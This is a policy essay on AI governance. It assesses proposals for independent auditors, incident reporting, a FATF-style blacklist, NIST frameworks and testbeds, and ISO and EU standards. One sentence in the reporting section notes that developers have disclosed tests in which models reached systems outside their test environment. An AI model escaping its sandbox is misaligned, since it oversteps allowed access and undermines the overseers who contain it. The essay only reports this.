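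Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators are SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to corporate clients. Whether Accenture would pass the Forum's test depends on what counts as "significant" business, and the Accord doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding that.

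Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The same article describes a pilot in which Google could not see an evaluator's test prompts. Auditors could test systems this way without revealing their methods.

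The supply of auditors may be a more immediate limit than the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of an auditing institute called AVERI, lists credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their numbers among the conditions for success. These goals conflict in the short run, because strict entry requirements reduce the number of auditors who qualify. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accreditation doesn't solve this problem, because auditors can apply an outdated test consistently.

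It would make sense to settle the rules on independence first, because ownership, side business and contingent fees are easy to define and the rules for them don't depend on the state of the science. Requirements for technical competence could follow as evaluators agree on methods.

### Cheaper standards and safer reporting

Recommendation 7 leaves standards access funds, whistleblower protection and anonymous risk reporting to professional organisations.

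US regulations often incorporate private standards that remain under copyright, so a firm may have to pay hundreds of dollars for the text of a rule it must obey, or travel to Washington to read a paper copy. Using the funds to share that expense is worthwhile, but the expense is small compared with the European estimate of what a quality system costs.

The whistleblower proposal rests on a weak example. Narayanan and colleagues describe OSHA's consultation programme as a way for private contractors to collect workers' complaints anonymously. But the employer requests the consultation, which is meant to find hazards with the employer's cooperation. A worker whose complaint is about the employer needs a separate route and protection from retaliation. A professional organisation could offer confidentiality and perhaps legal help, but it would take a law to stop a company from firing a worker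 for complaining.

Anonymous reporting could work better. Narayanan and colleagues want reports that nobody can trace to a company, with summaries for industry and government. This suits the thousands of hospitals and banks that use AI better than it suits the developers of the most advanced models, who are so few that the details of an incident may identify the company. Some of these developers already report under their own names. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

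NIST has started work on the subject. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work, but it has not yet set up a reporting scheme.

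### How FATF's lists work

Companies that ignore advice and avoid audits may still care about public embarrassment. Narayanan and colleagues take the idea of using it from FATF, which publishes two lists of countries three times a year. The grey list names countries under increased monitoring while they fix weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The black list names high-risk countries, and FATF calls on its members to apply enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and payments) to them and, in some cases, countermeasures.

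By 2023, 72 of the 98 countries that FATF had listed had reformed and left the lists. Narayanan and colleagues treat this as evidence that listing works, but the figure can't show that. FATF removes a country only after it has made the required reforms, and some countries would have made them anyway. The figure also isn't compared with reforms in similar countries that FATF never listed. It leaves out countries that reformed early to avoid being listed, so it could understate FATF's influence as easily as overstate it.

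Studies of money flows are better evidence. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper called *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. Both results suggest that being listed costs a country money, which gives its government a strong reason to reform.

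Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing made countries more likely to pass the laws FATF wanted. This pressure has less effect on governments with little access to foreign finance. Iran and North Korea were still on the black list in 2023, more than a decade after FATF first called for countermeasures against them.

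### Would a FATF for AI work?

Under Recommendation 8, the United States would open talks on a new body in the G7, the group of large advanced economies that founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. The body's grey list would name companies and countries that had "engaged in questionable conduct around AI". Its black list would name those with a documented history of unsafe behaviour and a reluctance to change.

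FATF can defend its listings because its assessors compare each country's laws and enforcement with an agreed standard, the 40 Recommendations. Narayanan and colleagues would blacklist anyone who engages in "questionable conduct", which gives assessors no such standard, or who routinely deploys AI products that cause harm. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will harm some of them even if it is unusually safe. The body keeping the blacklist would need to agree on rates of harm, or on specific precautions, before it could list anyone fairly.

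Listing companies would also depart from FATF's practice. FATF judges whether a government supervises its banks properly and leaves individual banks to that government. A body that listed companies would need investigators, access to confidential records and an appeals process, and it would probably face lawsuits. Its members would have to condemn firms they regard as national assets. China, home to several leading AI developers, belongs to FATF but not to the G7, so its companies could dismiss the lists as a rival bloc's opinion.

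FATF's lists and a blacklist of AI developers would differ most in what happens after publication. Narayanan and colleagues call FATF's lists non-regulatory, but banks act on them partly because national laws require extra checks on high-risk countries, so shame is only part of the pressure. No comparable group of firms has a duty to avoid a blacklisted AI developer. Governments could create similar pressure by refusing to buy from listed companies, and cloud providers or insurers might follow, but each of these steps would require its own rules.

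A narrower list would avoid most of these problems. It could name countries that have no system for reporting serious AI incidents, or companies that have missed a public commitment. The Accord's deadlines would suit a list of companies, since anyone could check in January which of the six had named an independent auditor.

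## How does the report relate to NIST and international standards work?

Audits and public lists both need a standard to judge firms against, and a standard can take longer to write than an AI model stays in use. Narayanan and colleagues give worker safety as an example. OSHA makes a rule in seven stages: it decides whether to act, drafts a proposal, publishes it, gathers and analyses comments and evidence, writes the final rule, publishes that, and deals with what follows. Workers or businesses almost always challenge the rule in court as too lax or too strict.

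OSHA's flowchart allows 52 to 138 months for all the steps up to publication of the final rule, so the speakers' 10 to 12 years is close to the agency's upper limit of 11.5 years. The Government Accountability Office found that standards took seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

Voluntary guidance can appear sooner than binding rules because NIST doesn't have to defend it in court. Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. OSHA's record is a good warning about binding AI rules, but the harder problem with voluntary guidance is keeping it up to date.

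### The Cybersecurity Framework and its successor

Narayanan and colleagues use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as their model for voluntary governance. NIST wrote the framework with companies, academics and other agencies. The first version, from February 2014, was for critical infrastructure. NIST broadened it in April 2018 to suit all kinds of organisations, and it became a basis for wider cybersecurity standards, including the language employers use for training and jobs.

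Narayanan and colleagues hoped that the AI RMF could start a similar process for AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets up its policies and responsibilities. It then works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and acts on them ("manage").

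They also thought that the four years between versions of the Cybersecurity Framework would be too slow for AI. NIST spent less than four years on the rewrite, since it released a public draft of the second version in January 2017. But users of an outdated text care about how long they wait for its replacement.

The AI RMF is now almost as old as the first Cybersecurity Framework was when NIST replaced it. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In the meantime, NIST has kept the framework usable by adding profiles, which let it respond to a new technology without revising the whole text. It published one on generative AI in July 2024 and is preparing another on critical infrastructure.

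In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These cuts would not bring the framework up to date technically. NIST could use the same revision to cover AI agents properly, but the instruction doesn't require it.

### A portal for technical news

Under Recommendation 9, companies would use a NIST website between versions to promptly report technical advances, such as a big increase in what AI systems can do or a fall in the resources needed to do it. NIST would check the quality of submissions. Contributors could also try out wording for future standards, which would give NIST a head start on the next revision.

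Narayanan and colleagues wanted to put the portal inside NIST's Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, which had opened in March 2023. NIST says the centre helps with applying the AI RMF and aligning it with work abroad. The centre collects examples of how organisations use the framework, but NIST's description doesn't mention a channel for technical advances.

A portal of this kind would probably attract mostly reports of success, because companies already announce those and have much less reason to tell a government website that their product has exposed a gap in the guidance. NIST's AI centre follows the technology more reliably by testing models itself. NIST says the centre evaluated two Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in 2026. The centre's findings don't depend on what developers choose to submit, though a small staff can test only a few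 models.

### How a Zero Draft becomes a standard

NIST can publish guidance by itself, but it can't turn that guidance into a consensus standard. A recognised body has to approve such a standard, according to NIST's March 2026 presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape*. People involved in AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible and a wider range of experts to help write them. These aims conflict because consulting more people takes longer.

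NIST's answer is to do much of the consulting before the formal process begins. Its "Zero Drafts" project, which it launched in March 2025, has five steps, as NIST describes them:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks outsiders which to put first, how broad each should be and what material to build on.
2. It selects a topic and publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. It collects comments and writes a first draft of the standard.
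4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

NIST proposed four topics for drafts and chose two. One draft covers public documentation of models and datasets, and lists the facts that developers should or could disclose. The other will give organisations a general framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), without prescribing particular methods. NIST set aside terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

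The documentation draft came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began, and NIST took comments until 16 September. The testing draft is still an outline. ISO standards typically take about three years from proposal to publication. If NIST submits the documentation draft in early 2027 and ISO works at its usual pace, the standard will appear in 2030, five years after NIST started. NIST hopes a thorough draft will help the standards body agree sooner, but the body can still change the text.

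Zero Drafts does part of what Narayanan and colleagues wanted from the portal, since outsiders help prepare the wording of future standards. It doesn't solve the problem of speed. A list of specific tests would probably be out of date by 2030, which is a good reason to leave methods out of the testing draft. A list of facts to disclose may last that long, because buyers will still want to know what a model is for and how its developer tested it.

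### Testing models and testing standards

In Recommendation 11, Narayanan and colleagues ask NIST to run testbeds that work like regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can try out products before facing the full rules. In the testbeds, experts would help companies find out whether their systems met voluntary standards. NIST would track how hard each standard was to follow and whether changes in the technology had made it outdated. It would also assess outsiders' proposals for new measures and benchmarks.

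In July 2026 NIST announced a testbed of a different kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST keeps the data private so developers can't train their models on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

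AITE opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, and to publish a leaderboard with scores and measures of uncertainty. The road map gives no dates for the phases, which depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

AITE measures how well models perform, while Recommendation 11 is about how well standards work, which a leaderboard of models can't show. To test a documentation standard, for example, NIST could give one group of buyers standardised documents and another group the developers' usual ones, then compare how often each group chose a model that suited its task.

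Similarly, the testbed that Narayanan and colleagues describe would show whether firms can follow a standard, but not whether following it prevents harm. Elsewhere they suggest comparing how often different organisations suffer incidents as a simple first measure of effectiveness in cybersecurity. This could mislead, because an organisation that follows a good security standard may notice attacks that others miss, and so report more of them.

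Any testbed also needs agreed measurement methods, and NIST has made more progress on these. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on tests in which software gives a language model a fixed series of tasks and scores the answers. The draft advises on choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

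A hospital or a bank may need a test that no existing benchmark provides. For such cases, NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's own goals. In November, NIST opened a third draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI, and evaluators often measure it to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

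These drafts are useful groundwork for Recommendation 11, because two laboratories that run the same benchmark in different ways can't tell whether a standard or their own procedure caused a difference in their results. The drafts are voluntary, and none is a consensus standard.

### The AI centre's new names

The drafts on benchmarks and uplift come from a NIST centre that has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

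The web page for NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says its duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre must also promote US interests by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and working with NIST staff to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

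That last aim is hard to reconcile with NIST's earlier advice. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) says that people will adopt standards widely only if they regard them as neutral between countries and technologies. A foreign expert who might accept an American draft on its technical merits has reason to distrust it if its sponsor's stated goal is dominance.

The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). The article also says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though the draft on uplift appeared 16 days later, and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters had already relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of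 the centre's senior officials to the White House. If the centre ran the testbeds in Recommendation 11, companies would need to trust that politics didn't affect the results.

### Did the report influence any of this?

Zero Drafts and AITE resemble parts of Recommendations 9 and 11, but both have other likely origins, so the resemblance doesn't show that NIST took the ideas from *Repurposing the Wheel*. NIST says it created Zero Drafts in response to repeated feedback from people who work on standards, and Congress had authorised AI testbeds a year before the report came out.

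Documented use of the report is limited. The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites it. The citation shows that researchers in the field read the report, but it is weak evidence that any agency acted on it.

### ISO's AI committee and the summits

Most formal AI standards come from international bodies. The best known is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that ISO and IEC have issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management, governance and terminology.

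The committee's main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023, a month after *Repurposing the Wheel*. It covers the management systems that certifiers now audit. A company that wants to meet it must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. Because the company chooses the tests, the standard can remain usable through several generations of models, but two certified companies may test their products in very different ways.

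SC 42 is now working on more specific topics. NIST lists contributions to a series on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A NIST expert is also editing a common data format for reports of AI incidents. If reporting schemes adopt the format, they could combine their records, which would make it easier to tell whether standards reduce harm.

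The report recommends that standards bodies meet at "biannual" summits so that their standards don't conflict (Recommendation 10). Narayanan and colleagues give an example from green building. Wood can reduce a building's carbon emissions, but only if foresters manage the forest sustainably and the timber doesn't travel too far. The organisation behind LEED therefore works with the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forests. General-purpose AI requires similar coordination, since a model used in both hospitals and banks could be subject to conflicting requirements.

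ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, held a similar summit, the International AI Standards Summit, in Seoul in December 2025. Such meetings can settle priorities and bring in countries that rarely take part, but they are too large and too short to reconcile two technical documents. "Crosswalks", tables that match the parts of one framework with those of another, are better for that, and NIST has published several for the AI RMF. A company that already follows one framework can use a crosswalk to see what it still has to do for the other.

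### Europe's late standards

The European Union gives voluntary standards a role in law. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, among other things, but leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard because it is safer and cheaper.

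CEN and CENELEC began work on a separate standard for quality management because they couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from harm by particular products.

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the binding high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the voluntary standards were late. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

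### Who should write the rules?

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI, without claiming they are ideal. They say critics should compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, not with a perfect regulator who is expert, fast and democratically accountable.

Much of their case rests on competition. If a government imposes a bad specification, everyone has to use it, whereas firms can ignore a bad private standard. Wi-Fi became the main way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to win. Standards bodies compete too. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

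The Wi-Fi example is less helpful for AI safety because anyone can notice a slow connection, but customers can't easily tell that a model is unsafe, and it may harm people who never bought it. Competition would then favour the cheaper standard, much as it favours the lenient certifier. The web consortium example also shows that private bodies can be slow. The U.S. Green Building Council can update LEED quickly because it owns the standard, while ISO needs agreement among national members with different interests.

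Mueller and Yoo accept that industry may capture the process and that private standards lack democratic authority. They believe that good design and government support can reduce both problems. The EU relies more on legal control. The Commission decides which standards to request, assesses the results and can refuse to list a standard that falls short. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". The EU's Court of Justice added a check in March 2024 when it ruled that the public interest requires free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

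These powers are useful only if the Commission can recognise a weak standard. Many people with that expertise work for AI companies, which also send experts to the committees that write the standards.
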